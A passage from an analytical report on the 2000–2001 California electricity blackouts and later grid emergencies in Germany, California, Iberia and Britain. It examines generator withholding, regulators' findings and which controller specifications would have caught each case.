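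The two findings disagree mainly about four days in March and May. By the CPUC's own figures, on 17, 18 and 21 January there was almost no unused power that could have reached the customers who lost supply. If the reported outages were genuine, then on either account withholding by the five suppliers didn't cause the January blackouts.

### Why the same hours gave opposite readings

Whether a plant counts as withheld on those four days depends on what "available" means. The CPUC's staff counted capacity as available if it had not been reported broken, bought as reserve or already used. Capacity can meet this definition and still be of no use to an operator who needs it within ten minutes.

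Start-up time is the most important example. An outage database lists a cold steam plant as available even if it can't start in time, because nothing is wrong with it. Reliant said that when buyers rejected its offers in the day-ahead market, it usually concluded that nobody needed the power and left its plants off. By the time the ISO ran short the next afternoon, Reliant couldn't start them. The CPUC's staff refused to allow for this. They argued that everyone knew the day-ahead market was failing to secure enough power, with a gap that sometimes reached 12,000 MW, so the owners should have warmed up their plants without waiting for an order. They conceded that the ISO could also have ordered the plants to start earlier.

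The records fit both accounts, because an owner would have left the plant off whether they hoped for a higher price or didn't want to burn fuel without a buyer.

The CPUC's staff could also have mistaken reserve for unused capacity. They subtracted the reserve that appeared in the ISO's hourly schedules, but this would miss a plant that the ISO had told in real time to stand by if nobody entered the order in the schedules. The staff had begun to search for such cases and had found none that affected their conclusions.

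On 8 May, the ISO cut off 400 MW of demand across the state between three and five in the afternoon. In the original study, Duke alone had 916 and 1,055 MW of unused capacity in those two hours, which made it the clearest culprit in the report. Duke replied that the ISO had turned its plants down by up to 600 MW that day. The ISO confirmed that it had lowered Duke's output during the blackouts, using automatic signals that Duke had agreed to accept.

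An operator can have a good reason to turn plants down during a rolling blackout. It disconnects whole neighbourhoods and can only estimate how much power each one is drawing. If it disconnects more demand than it meant to, it has to reduce supply to match. The ISO mentioned this uncertainty and changes in imports, but the CPUC's staff thought the explanation incomplete. They didn't have the data to tell which plants the ISO had turned down, or for how long. If the ISO turned Duke's plants down by the full 600 MW in both hours, Duke's unexplained capacity shrinks to 316 and 455 MW. That alone would have been enough to prevent the blackout in only one of the two hours.

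The ISO hadn't checked the reasons owners gave for their outages. It also warned that its outage data might be inaccurate before January 2001 and that investigators should use it only for a broad picture. The data overstated some outages and understated others. On 30 March, for example, the database listed a unit at Huntington Beach as out of service all day, while a CPUC inspector on site recorded it as ready for full load.

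Small errors could change the result in some hours. A 1 per cent error in the capacity of the five suppliers' plants is 166 MW, and the suppliers claimed that ageing plants often couldn't reach their rated output. On 19 March, two of the northern hours that the study counted as avoidable had margins of only 47 and 63 MW. In other hours, the margin was too wide for errors of this size to matter. On 20 March, the plants of Dynegy, Reliant and Williams in Southern California always had at least 522 MW unused, while the ISO cut at most 252 MW there.

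Very few records show what happened at a single plant just before a blackout. One covers a plant that was out of service on 7 May. At 3:28 p.m. the plant told the office that sold its power that it would be running again at 4:27. The ISO called for about 100 MW from it at 4:37 and again at 4:44. The office declined both times, citing the outage, and at 4:45 the ISO cut off 300 MW of customers. The plant accepted similar instructions after 5:07. The CPUC's staff concluded that the office had failed to check whether the plant was back. The 100 MW was about a third of the power that customers lost, and the cause may have been a missed telephone call rather than deliberate withholding.

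Usable capacity probably stood idle during most of the March and May blackouts. It is not known how much of it the owners held back to profit from higher prices, and neither the CPUC nor FERC designed its work to find out.

### The outages that both reviews took as given

In an average hour of statewide power cuts, the five suppliers had 942 MW of unused capacity and had reported another 5,866 MW out of service. The CPUC and FERC disagreed about the 942 MW. Neither determined whether the 5,866 MW of reported outages were real.

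On 17 January, the North needed roughly 450 MW more than the CPUC's staff had found. Falsely reporting a single large northern unit as broken would have been enough to cause that day's blackout.

The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that plants with a record 11,500 MW of capacity were offline for repairs during the January blackouts, twice the normal amount. This figure includes plants that did not belong to the five suppliers. With a normal level of outages, California would have had several thousand megawatts to spare, although some of that capacity would have been across Path 15 from the areas that were blacked out.

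The outages have a plausible innocent explanation. Most of the gas plants dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and several owners said they had run them much harder during the crisis than in earlier years. Owners also tend to schedule major repairs for the cooler months. A FERC study published on 1 February 2001 concluded that engineering problems explained the outages. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), later responded that a real fault doesn't rule out deliberate withholding, according to *Oil & Gas Journal*'s *GAO says FERC California study insufficient on market abuse question*. For example, an owner who finds a worn pump can still decide how quickly to replace it.

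The CPUC's inspectors documented several outages they considered suspicious. On 2 January, AES and Williams lost a 432 MW unit at Alamitos, near Los Angeles, when an operator opened the wrong valve during a performance test. The ISO had asked plants to restrict maintenance that day. Staff then found a worn-out pump and a damaged valve, and the unit didn't return to full output until 18 January. On 17 January, a technician's test shut down a unit at Dynegy's Encina plant that had been producing about 250 MW.

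The inspectors didn't establish that either incident was deliberate. Both plants were in Southern California, which had no blackouts in January. Path 15 was already at or near capacity, so the CPUC's own analysis implies that neither plant could have helped the North much. The two outages did matter to businesses in the South, where the ISO was cutting power to customers who had agreed to interruptions.

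FERC eventually looked for physical withholding over the whole period. In March 2003, the month of its staff's review of the blackout days, FERC (2003) announced that new material from the parties to the refund case indicated that generators might have physically withheld power, and said it would send the generators data requests. FERC's *Staff's Initial Report on Physical Withholding by Generators* (2003) followed in August. The staff had opened the inquiry because FERC's final report on the western markets had suggested a "significant possibility" of physical withholding from California. That suggestion doesn't contradict the March review, which made no finding about days without blackouts. The August report was preliminary and came with notices to the companies, at least one of which had received its questions too late to answer in full.

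The most explicit evidence about a blackout day came from Enron, an energy company outside the five, which collapsed in 2001. In 2005, a public utility in Snohomish County, Washington, released recordings of Enron's traders. In one, a trader asks staff at a Las Vegas power plant to come up with a reason to shut it down. The plant was out of service on 17 January 2001, the first day of rolling blackouts in Northern California.

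The recording is very clear evidence of intent. But the plant could produce only 52 MW, about a tenth of the 500 MW that the ISO cut that day. Its power would most likely have entered California from the south and met the same congestion on Path 15. Even without the shutdown, the ISO would almost certainly have had to order the blackout. The case does show that someone could disguise withholding as maintenance during the crisis, and that a database of reported outages would not have revealed it.

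### Drought, full lines and unpaid bills

California had long relied on power from dams in the Pacific Northwest. A drought there left much less water behind the dams, and Joskow and Kahn say that imports from the region had evaporated by the end of 2000. They count the lower imports among the ordinary causes of high prices, but warn that traders outside California could have withheld power and that nobody had the data to check. Even if traders did withhold power, the drought removed a supply that the ISO could not replace quickly.

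Transmission limits explain why the January blackouts stopped at the middle of the state. The CPUC's staff found substantial unused capacity in Southern California on those days, but sending that power north would have overloaded Path 15. Operators must keep the flow on that path low enough for the western grid to survive the sudden failure of two major lines or plants. A line limit alone had already caused a blackout on 14 June 2000, when the state as a whole had enough power but the ISO cut off 100 MW of demand in the San Francisco Bay Area because it couldn't get the power to customers there.

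The utilities' financial collapse probably did the most damage. Because retail prices were fixed, every hour of high wholesale prices added to their losses, and by mid-January 2001 the two largest could no longer pay all their bills. The Power Exchange stopped operating that month, and the state's Department of Water Resources began buying power in the utilities' place. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which served most of Northern California, filed for bankruptcy protection in April.

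Sellers had reason to worry about payment. The CPUC recorded that PG&E's overdue obligations rose from $1.5 billion to $3.3 billion between 31 January and 8 March. Its cash rose almost as much over the same period, from $0.8 billion to $2.5 billion. PG&E was accumulating cash by leaving bills unpaid, although it did not have enough to pay them all.

The companies with the most to lose were small independent generators with long-term contracts to supply the utilities. Many of them had received little or nothing for months, and some could no longer pay for gas. Estimates at the time were that they had shut down about 3,000 MW of capacity by 19 March, several times the load the ISO cut that day. Most businesses stop delivering to a customer who doesn't pay, so calling these shutdowns withholding would stretch the word's usual meaning.

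The large suppliers made the same argument, with less success. The CPUC's staff pointed out that the suppliers had kept selling as the utilities' credit worsened, and that they could have charged a premium for the risk. That risk largely disappeared once the state, which had a legal right to recover its costs, was buying the power. Reliant complained that the department had for a time refused to guarantee payment in the ISO's markets, which made it harder to offer power there.

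The utilities also contributed to the last-minute rush for power. Knowledge Problem's *California Puc Study Of 2000-2001 Blackouts Adds Little Substance*, a post on an economics blog, criticises the CPUC's staff for ignoring this. In the day-ahead market, the utilities had scheduled less demand than they expected, leaving the ISO to buy the rest in real time, where prices were capped. The utilities replied that they did this because generators were offering too little power in the earlier markets, or were charging very high prices for it. Either way, the ISO had to find thousands of megawatts within hours, when it was too late for many steam plants to start.

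These causes aren't independent of withholding. If market power caused much of the price increase in summer 2000, it also caused much of the utilities' losses. Those losses led to unpaid bills, which took about 3,000 MW out of service before the March blackouts. On this argument, withholding in August helped cause a blackout in March, even if every large plant was running as hard as it could by then. FERC's finding about the seven blackout days would still be correct, but withholding would be among the causes.

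The argument is persuasive but depends on other conditions. If retail prices had risen with wholesale prices, or if the utilities had bought most of their power in advance, the same withholding would have made electricity expensive without bankrupting anyone. Some of the losses would also have occurred in a competitive market, because gas and permits had become more expensive.

The interruption contracts also link the early shortages to the later blackouts. PG&E's large business customers had agreed to at most 100 hours without power in a year, and the ISO asked them for 104 hours in January alone. The CPUC then suspended penalties for customers who ignored an interruption order. By March, the ISO probably had fewer customers it could interrupt under contract before it had to black out everyone else. In its revised figures, the CPUC attributes 45 per cent of northern interruption hours that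 winter and spring to the five suppliers' failure to produce power they could have produced. Those hours may have used up some of the contracted interruptions that could have prevented the March blackouts.

The CPUC's staff also noted that blackouts and interruptions nearly stopped after June 2001, when FERC imposed a must-offer obligation and a price cap across the West, even though summer demand was higher. This is suggestive, but Californians had also cut their consumption sharply, the state had become a creditworthy buyer and spot prices had fallen, so it is unclear from the timing alone how much the new obligation achieved.

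In April 2003, FERC's chairman told Congress that the staff had found significant manipulation. The staff still held their earlier view that a supply shortage and a flawed market were the root causes of the crisis (FERC, 2003). The evidence fits that account reasonably well. Withholding raised prices and weakened the utilities. Idle plants probably prolonged or deepened the March and May blackouts, while those in January seem to have come from outages, low imports and a full transmission line. That judgement would change if many of the January outages were false.

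### What each specification would have caught

Grid control during the crisis would have met a specification that covered only operating security, because the rolling blackouts kept the western grid from collapsing.

If the specification had also limited unserved demand, it would have recorded a violation or a failed supply assumption on each blackout day, but it would not have identified the cause. It would have been most useful on 8 May, when a controller bound by it would have had to show that lowering Duke's output during a blackout was necessary to protect the grid. The ISO itself made that decision, so it is the only cause in this history that a proof about the controller could have covered directly. The specification would also have included the limit on Path 15, as any physical model of the network must.

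A must-offer obligation would have applied to the idle capacity in March and May and, if it had extended to Nevada, to the Las Vegas shutdown. Without a clause requiring owners to warm up slow plants before an expected shortage, Reliant could have left its plants cold and still complied. In January the obligation would have helped only if inspectors could have exposed false outages within hours. It would not have helped with the drought or the full transmission line. The small generators would have breached it by refusing to run without pay.

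A specification that made withholding unprofitable could have had an effect much earlier in the events that led to the blackouts. The supplier that had sold most of its output in advance showed no sign of withholding in the summer of 2000. If the other suppliers had sold as much in advance, at prices agreed before the crisis, the utilities would have lost far less money, and the small generators might have been running in March. But the models of strategic behaviour described earlier assume that sellers are paid the market price. From January 2001 that assumption was false for much of the market, so a verifier using it would have predicted plenty of supply from companies that were about to shut down.

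Keeping enough spare supply to replace the largest owner's plants, whatever the reason for losing them, would have covered the widest range of causes. AES and Williams had the largest portfolio, at 3,970 MW. That much spare supply would also have replaced the 3,000 MW of unpaid small generators, although they had no owner in common and weren't withholding. It wouldn't have covered every loss at once, because the five suppliers' reported outages and unused capacity together averaged about 6,800 MW during statewide cuts. Spare supply equal to the 7,695 MW that the two largest owners controlled would have been enough in an average hour, before counting the drought. Part of the 6,800 MW was ordinary maintenance, which planners would have allowed for separately.

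A single number for the whole state would still have missed the January blackouts, because the spare plants could have been in Southern California. The limit would have needed separate values for the two sides of Path 15, each with a minimum notice period. Sheffrin's index, calculated for the hour of highest demand, would have drawn attention to the summer, but all seven blackout days fell between January and early May.

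Such a check would also have had to fail early enough for someone to act on it. A warning in early 1999 might have led to new plants before the drought, or to advance contracts. In January 2001, the ISO's operators would have learned nothing new from a warning.

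## Market conduct in later grid emergencies

Since the California crisis of 2000–2001, companies' conduct has contributed to emergencies, or to very high costs, on grids with quite different rules. This weakens an argument that a defender of purely physical limits could make, that California was a special case because it had frozen retail prices and its utilities couldn't pay their bills. Most of the later conduct was lawful, or broke a duty that has little to do with manipulation.

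### Germany, June 2019

On 6, 12 and 25 June 2019, Germany's four system operators needed more balancing power than they held in reserve. *A day-ahead market model for power systems* (Stankovski, Gjorgiev and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of nearly 6,000 MW on 6 June and nearly 10,000 MW on 12 June. The operators used all their reserve, interrupted some demand, and bought power on the exchange and from neighbouring countries. There was no blackout, and Bundesnetzagentur (2020), the German energy regulator, credits strong support from European partners with keeping the system stable.

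In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Gefährdung der Versorgungssicherheit durch Engpässe in der Stromerzeugung* (2019), the German federal government told parliament that enough capacity had been available at all times. On 25 June, 7,000 MW of plants and flexible demand was still on offer in the market.

The problem arose in balancing groups, the accounts that suppliers and traders keep with the operators. Each company must match the power entering its group with the power leaving it in every quarter-hour. If the group is short, the operators fill the gap from reserve and charge the company an imbalance price. On the three days in June, exchange prices for some quarter-hours rose to as much as €1,300 per megawatt-hour, well above the imbalance price that traders could expect. A company that was short had no financial reason to buy power, and it could make money by selling power it didn't have.

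If the expected imbalance price were €300/MWh, a trader who sold 100 MW for a quarter-hour at €1,300/MWh and delivered nothing would receive €32,500, pay €7,500 for the imbalance and keep €25,000.

The rules for setting the imbalance price had created this opportunity. In their first analysis, *Systembilanzabweichung 06.06.19, 12.06.19, 25/26.06.19* (2019), the four operators explained that the formula followed hourly exchange prices, which had stayed moderate, and ignored the quarter-hourly ones. A recent change in how they chose reserve suppliers had also kept down the price of balancing energy, and therefore the imbalance price.

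Inaccurate weather forecasts also contributed. A fast-moving storm front made wind output hard to predict on 6 and 12 June. On 12 June the power exchange also stopped for an hour's maintenance while solar output was climbing, which made it harder for traders to correct their errors. On 25 June, however, the grid was badly short of power even though the operators found no large forecast error.

In *Aktuelle Entwicklungen in der Regelleistung* (2020), the operators (50Hertz, Amprion, TenneT and TransnetBW) concluded that short selling had been decisive. Some companies had reduced their scheduled balance shortly before delivery, exactly when the exchange price passed the highest imbalance price they could expect. The timing is good evidence that they were responding to the price. But on 12 June the operators traced only 3,000 MW of the roughly 10,000 MW gap to ten balancing groups. The rest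 came from other companies or from forecast errors, so the conclusion is easier to accept for 25 June.

The regulator pursued two kinds of case, one over the duty to balance and the other over manipulation. Bundesnetzagentur (2020) found that five companies had failed in their duty to balance and objected to generation forecasts that included power they didn't have. This finding amounted to a warning. In *Market manipulation in the wholesale energy market* (2020), Bundesnetzagentur identified 21 suspicious trading situations and opened proceedings against three companies. *Fines for manipulation of wholesale energy market* (2021) records that it later fined two of them for 15 situations. Energi Danmark had to pay €200,000 and Optimax Energy €175,000, subject to appeal. The regulator reasoned that their offers gave a misleading signal because the power didn't exist and the companies didn't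 intend to obtain it.

Germany's emergency therefore involved some manipulation, a wider failure to meet an obligation, and a price rule that rewarded both.

This case is also the reverse of withholding, because traders sold power that no plant would produce. A controller that added up the companies' schedules could have calculated that supply and demand would balance in the next quarter-hour when they would not. Even the operators' own purchases on the exchange may not have helped much. The operators asked for an investigation into whether the sellers had delivered the power, since sellers had no financial reason to do so at those prices.

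The regulator responded with three new rules in December 2019. *German grid agency strengthens supply security after strains in June* (Eriksen, 2019) describes them as an attempt to make companies manage their accounts more carefully. From July 2020, the imbalance price also had to differ from an index of exchange prices close to delivery by at least 25 per cent and at least €10. With that index at €1,300, the trader in the example would pay at least €1,625 and lose at least €325 per megawatt-hour. A specification that makes withholding unprofitable takes the same approach.

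A ban on open positions might be a mistake. Britain allows traders with no plants or customers to buy or sell power and settle the difference at the imbalance price. Cary and Morstyn (2026), in *Speculative Imbalance Positions by Non-Physical Traders*, recalculated Britain's balancing for 2021–2024 without these positions and found that the traders had reduced the volume of balancing by 16 to 20 per cent and its cost by £347–396 million. In Britain, the imbalance price generally follows the cost of the last balancing action, so a trader who expects a shortage profits by buying power ahead of time, which usually causes a plant to produce more. The calculation omits effects on wholesale prices, so the total benefit to consumers is less certain. But it suggests that whether open positions endanger a grid or help it depends on how the operator sets the imbalance price.

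### California, August 2020

On the evenings of 14 and 15 August 2020, during a heat wave across the western United States, CAISO ordered California's first rolling blackouts since 2001. About half a million homes and businesses lost power on the first evening and fewer on the second.

CAISO, the CPUC and the California Energy Commission (CEC), which forecasts demand, investigated the outages. Troutman Energy Report's *CAISO, CEC, and CPUC Conclude Several Factors Caused Mid-August Outages in California* (2020) summarises their preliminary findings, which attributed the outages to extreme heat, a shortfall in planning and certain practices in the day-ahead market. The agencies kept this explanation in their final analysis, which CPUC (2021) announced the following January.

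California's planning failed because its requirements for spare capacity centred on the afternoon peak in demand, when solar output is high. The blackouts came after half past six, when solar output was disappearing and people still had their air conditioning on. *California's Outages Blamed On Warming Climate* (Sioshansi, 2021) argues that this pattern ultimately left CAISO unable to meet demand, although extreme heat contributed. Sioshansi also has a point about who wrote the *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* (CAISO, CPUC and CEC, 2020). As the report sets out, the three bodies were responsible for the forecasts, the capacity requirements and the running of the grid, so they were partly judging their own work.

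Retail suppliers scheduled too little demand in the day-ahead market, so the shortage did not become visible until it was too late to do much about it. The day before delivery, suppliers schedule the demand they expect, and an auction matches it with plants. Any power left over can be sold to neighbouring states. Suppose that customers will use 46,000 MW tomorrow evening, but suppliers schedule only 44,000 MW and plants offer 47,000 MW. There appears to be 3,000 MW to spare, and 2,000 MW is sold for export. The next evening, only 45,000 MW remains for California, which is 1,000 MW less than customers need, even before counting reserve.

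Virtual bids made this worse. A trader can sell power day-ahead without owning a plant and buy it back in real time, which normally helps bring the two prices together. But when supply is tight, a virtual sale makes it look more plentiful than it is. If traders in the example had sold another 1,000 MW virtually, the auction could have committed a further 1,000 MW to exports with no plant to supply it.

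As a safeguard, CAISO ran a second calculation after the auction, using its own demand forecast, to check that enough real plants would be running. But the software kept exports scheduled in the auction even when physical supply couldn't support them. CAISO corrected this within weeks, and it suspended virtual bidding for several days during the heat wave.

CAISO's market monitor looked for manipulation, which anyone who remembered 2001 would have suspected. It reported in November 2020 that it had found no evidence that manipulation explained the market's results. The monitor is a department of CAISO but reports separately from the staff who run the market, and it criticised the treatment of exports.

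Some under-scheduling was unintentional. In testimony to the CPUC, a consumer group's witness argued that the large utilities were too slow to give smaller retail suppliers their customers' latest meter readings, which made the suppliers' forecasts less accurate. The witness quoted a passage from the final analysis that called for more frequent data. In 2000, by contrast, the utilities under-scheduled knowingly.

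California's 2020 blackouts were largely a failure of planning, made worse by lawful trading under poor rules. A must-offer obligation wouldn't have prevented them, because the false information was about demand and exports. A controller that compared its own demand forecast with physical supply, and ignored the suppliers' schedules and the virtual bids, would have had a day's warning and a chance to refuse the exports.

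### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power within seconds. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) says operators restored the last supplies after about 17 hours. The grid's voltage had risen too high, though there was no shortage of generation. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's system operators, calls the event the first blackout of its kind in Europe.

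Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering energy. Power plants can feed it in, which raises the voltage, or absorb it, which lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded lines feed it in as well. If a plant that has been absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage nearby rises by approximately

$$\frac{\Delta V}{V} \approx \frac{\Delta Q}{S_{\text{sc}}}$$

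where $\Delta Q$ is the absorption lost and $S_{\text{sc}}$ measures the electrical strength of the grid at that point. Take a strength of 10,000 megavolt-amperes, and suppose that plants absorbing 150 megavars disconnect. The voltage on a 400-kilovolt (kV) line goes up by 1.5 per cent, or 6 kV. Spain allowed this part of its network to run at up to 435 kV, against 420 kV in Portugal, and plants could start to disconnect at around 440 kV. From 435 kV, this one loss would therefore be enough to set off the next.

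ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) reports that Granada lost 355 MW of generation at 12:32:57. Nineteen seconds later Badajoz lost 727 MW, and a second after that another 928 MW disconnected in several provinces. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Automatic relays cut off customers to reduce load but couldn't stop the collapse, because lightly loaded lines tend to push the voltage up further.

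Did the plants supply the voltage control they owed? The panel's answer differs between conventional plants and renewables.

Conventional plants had to keep their reactive power in line with a reference value at least 75 per cent of the time. Some didn't, though the panel acknowledges that they may have had exemptions. The rule didn't specify how fast a plant had to respond, and a plant that missed the target faced no financial consequence. Most of the renewable plants the panel discussed ran at a fixed ratio of reactive to active power, as the rules generally required. They therefore absorbed less reactive power when they produced less active power, regardless of the voltage.

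A standard that each plant has to meet only 75 per cent of the time can't support a proof about every moment. If ten plants each met the target exactly and independently, all ten would be in line at once only about 6 per cent of the time ($0.75^{10} \approx 0.056$). All ten could comply with the standard and still fail during a critical minute.

Other causes involved equipment and operation. Many plants had protection settings that broke the requirements or didn't suit the grid's needs. The operator, Red Eléctrica, switched its shunt reactors (coils that absorb reactive power) by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected. ENTSO-E (2026) also lists rapid reductions in plants' output. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that growing renewable output had pushed down day-ahead prices that morning. Plants with no limit on how fast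 they could change output sometimes disturbed the voltage about as much as switching grid equipment does. An owner who cuts production when the price falls is responding lawfully to the market, but on this grid it was hazardous to do so that quickly.

The causes the panel identified don't include market manipulation, and it left questions of liability to national authorities. The Spanish government's report of June 2025 blamed both Red Eléctrica, for scheduling too few conventional plants for voltage control, and some of the plants that were running, for absorbing less reactive power than they should have. Sanchez Molina, in *Shedding light on the Iberian blackout*, finds that the panel's earlier factual report broadly matches the government's account. Red Eléctrica and the power companies still disagree about who was responsible, with Red Eléctrica stressing the plants' failings and the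 companies saying that it planned badly.

The panel's physical explanation is convincing, but it is much less clear how much blame each side deserves. According to Modern Power Systems, the panel had considerable difficulty getting good data from several Spanish generating companies and distribution operators. The panel's leaders came from Austria and Hungary, but the list of members reprinted in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) includes an expert from Red Eléctrica and three from the Spanish regulator, and nobody from a generating company.

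The Spanish case is the most troubling of the later ones for a certified controller. The argument for physical limits relied on load shedding as a last resort, but load shedding was the wrong remedy in Spain. The guarantee against collapse would have needed an assumption about how plants respond to voltage, and whether that assumption holds depends partly on whether owners meet their obligations.

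This conduct is easier to check than withholding. Meters at a plant's connection record its reactive power, so a rule could require the plant to stay within a small tolerance of its reference value at all times, and the operator could see a breach within seconds. The engineer would have to choose the time limits carefully. Spanish voltages exceeded the normal level by more than 10 per cent for only 16 seconds, and under Europe's official incident scale a high voltage is a violation only after 30 seconds. A controller that copied this threshold would have recorded no voltage violation before the collapse.

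### Britain's evening peaks

Britain avoided blackouts, but doing so was expensive. Companies submit their planned output for each half-hour, and the operator then adjusts it through the balancing mechanism, in which companies state what they would charge to produce more. Ofgem's *Guidance* (2023) describes the mechanism as the operator's main tool for matching supply and demand in real time.

Some older plants can't restart for up to six hours after they switch off. In the winters of 2021–22 and 2022–23, owners of such plants told the grid operator at short notice that they would stop before the evening peak. *IOLC Draft Guidance* (2023), from the British energy regulator Ofgem, explains that they revised their planned output to zero and then submitted inflated offers. If the operator needed a plant at six in the evening, it had to pay the plant to run all afternoon. On the most expensive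 days, these plants charged up to £6,000 per megawatt-hour for five or six hours, according to an Ofgem statement quoted in Utility Week.

At that price, a 400 MW plant that runs for five hours receives £12 million. If the operator needed it only for the last hour, the power in that hour effectively cost £30,000 per megawatt-hour.

City AM's *Ofgem clamps down on generators gaming the system* reports that balancing costs from November 2021 to February 2022 came to over £1.5 billion, about three times the usual amount. This practice explains only part of the increase. Ofgem attributed much of it to volatile energy markets and the pandemic.

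This was economic withholding backed by a threat of physical withholding. The owner offered the plant at a high price, and if the offer had been refused, the plant would have been unavailable for the peak. Such an owner could charge any price to a controller with a proven duty to serve all demand, because the owner would know that the controller had to accept any offer that prevented a shortage.

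In October 2023 Ofgem introduced the Inflexible Offers Licence Condition instead of relying on its existing rules against manipulation. The condition forbids plant owners from benefiting excessively from offers they make after cutting a plant's planned output to zero within the day. Ofgem (2023) had consulted on applying it to plants that must stay off for more than 60 minutes. Because the condition concerns how owners run their plants and what they charge, Ofgem can enforce it without proving deceit, but it must still decide how much profit is excessive, which can be as contentious as intent.

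EPUKI (2023), a company that owns British power plants, objected that the proposal no longer targeted particular sharp practices and instead covered every offer from certain plants with a planned output of zero. The company had an interest in a narrower rule, but honest owners can also have good reasons to switch plants off, and a broad rule affects them too. In its evaluation of the winter of 2024–25, Ofgem (2025) still attributed the earlier jump in costs partly to these short-notice withdrawals. It found that the condition had moderated the prices of plants that decided at short notice not to run, but had mixed results for other offers from inflexible plants on days when supply was tight.

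Price limits can also be dangerous. In June 2022, Australia's operator suspended the national spot market for nine days after a price cap fell below many plants' fuel costs and their owners withdrew offers.

### Sorting the cases

Two kinds of specification give very different results for the German, Californian, Iberian and British cases. One bans manipulation but ignores lawful conduct and ordinary breaches of duty. The other sets only physical limits, either for operating security alone or for unserved demand as well. In the table, "yes" means only that the harm or the conduct would have violated the specification, not that a controller could have prevented it.

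| Case | Main kind of conduct | Ban on manipulation | Operating security only | Security and unserved demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2019 | Broken duty to balance and some manipulation, under a bad price rule | Partly | Yes, if it requires enough reserve | Yes, if it requires enough reserve |
| California, 2020 | Lawful trading under bad rules, after poor planning | No | No | Yes |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Some broken duties, weak rules and disputed operation | No | Yes | Yes |
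| Britain, 2021–2023 | High prices that existing rules didn't clearly forbid | No | No | No |

A specification that banned only manipulation would have missed three of the four cases and covered part of the fourth. A specification limited to operating security would have missed two, because it permits rolling blackouts and doesn't limit prices. If it had also covered unserved demand, it would have missed only the British case, where customers lost money but not power.

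That comparison makes the physical specification look somewhat better than it is. In Germany, California and Spain, its proof could easily have relied on a company report or promise that turned out to be false: that traders would deliver what they sold, that suppliers had scheduled all their demand, or that plants would hold the voltage. The specification would have classed the result as unsafe, but the guarantee wouldn't have applied. So in these cases, false assumptions matter at least as much as permissive specifications in explaining how a guarantee can fail to cover withholding.

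Routine, lawful conduct can also change physical outcomes on the grid. Stankovski and colleagues simulated cascading failures on a standard 118-node test network divided into three zones. When companies scheduled plants for profit in a day-ahead market, up to 80 per cent more demand went unserved than when a single optimiser with full knowledge of the grid chose the schedule. The modelled companies broke no rules, but they didn't know the limits on lines within each zone. A proof that assumes ideal dispatch could therefore overestimate security, although the simulation covered only one artificial network.

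The intermediate position, enough spare supply to replace the largest owner's plants, would have had mixed results. It might have covered the Californian shortfall, provided the extra power wasn't exported. It would have reduced the British owners' bargaining power. In Germany, capacity was already plentiful, but the operators had no right to call on it in time. In Spain, the grid needed voltage control rather than more megawatts.

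These four cases can't show how often manipulation contributes to grid emergencies. They were chosen because they are well documented and differ from one another, and a different selection would give different counts. Investigators also put different amounts of effort into looking for manipulation. The German regulator examined more than one hundred million pieces of trading and balancing data before it fined two companies, whereas the European panel set out to explain a voltage collapse, not to examine trades.

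## Whether regulators and system operators can act in time

Leaving market abuse to regulators protects customers only if the regulators deter it or stop it while it is happening. A grid controller has seconds to respond when a plant fails, and perhaps a few hours when an owner falsely reports a fault. The German regulator fined two traders about two years after the shortages of June 2019, and British plant owners charged inflated prices for two winters before Ofgem changed their licences. California has the longest record, running from operators' telephone calls during the emergencies of 2000 to a refund decision in 2021.

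### Orders the operator could not enforce

The ISO's tariff, its federally approved rulebook, let it order any generator to produce power. But the ISO told the CPUC that "in real time the ISO cannot force any plant to run". It directly controlled only the megawatts that owners had sold it as regulation, a type of reserve that follows the operator's automatic signals from second to second. Some owners pointed out that the ISO also had "reliability must-run" contracts with their plants, but those contracts covered congested transmission lines, not a general shortage of power.

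For most other power, the ISO depended on owners to follow instructions. An owner could submit an offer at any price it chose up to 45 minutes before the hour, and the ISO sent an electronic instruction if it needed the power. Until December 2000, the owner could still decline without a penalty. The CPUC's staff counted 311 instructions that owners declined for "economic considerations", although the owners had set the prices themselves. Owners didn't respond to another 1,623, more than a third of which were for at least 50 MW. The staff left out instructions for less than 5 MW but counted repeated calls on the same offer within an hour separately.

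The ISO's logs record some of the arguments. On 19 November 2000, an operator ordered several units to start for the next day, when the ISO expected an emergency. The company's representatives first asked who would pay for the start, and suggested that the ISO reduce demand instead. Within an hour they declared the units out of service for lack of staff, and the units didn't return until 5 December. On 6 December, another company refused to start 580 MW of generation without a guaranteed price, then called back minutes later to say that air-quality limits made the plants unavailable. The CPUC had to leave out the companies' names because the logs were confidential.

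Some sellers refused for reasons other than raising prices. Knowledge Problem argues that sellers had good reason to fear they wouldn't be paid, and that the ISO's staff were too overwhelmed by last-minute transactions to manage the plants well. This is a reasonable objection to treating all 1,623 unanswered instructions as deliberate, though the ISO was short of the power whatever the reason.

In December 2000, FERC allowed the ISO to penalise owners who declined instructions without good cause. By the end of May 2001, the ISO had imposed $73 million in penalties for 879 violations. Of these, 441 violations, with penalties of $33 million, occurred on days with blackouts or interruptions. At least one company disputed some of the charges. The average penalty was about $83,000. A company selling 3,000 MW at the market price would recover that in one hour if its refusal raised the price by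 $28 per megawatt-hour. Owners still declined instructions 262 times on economic grounds during a continuous top-level emergency from 18 January to 16 February 2001, and the CPUC's staff thought the penalties may have been too small to deter them.

From 14 December 2000 to 9 February 2001, the federal Department of Energy also issued emergency orders requiring generators and traders to supply all their available power when the ISO asked for it each night. Price disputes could be settled later. The blackouts of 17, 18 and 21 January happened while these orders were in force.

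The orders probably failed to prevent those blackouts because they covered only *available* power. Owners did not have to supply power from a plant they reported as broken. On 17 December, three days after the first order, the five large suppliers reported half their capacity out of service. Owners could also refuse if running a plant would break state or federal law, and nobody could settle such an objection before the evening peak.

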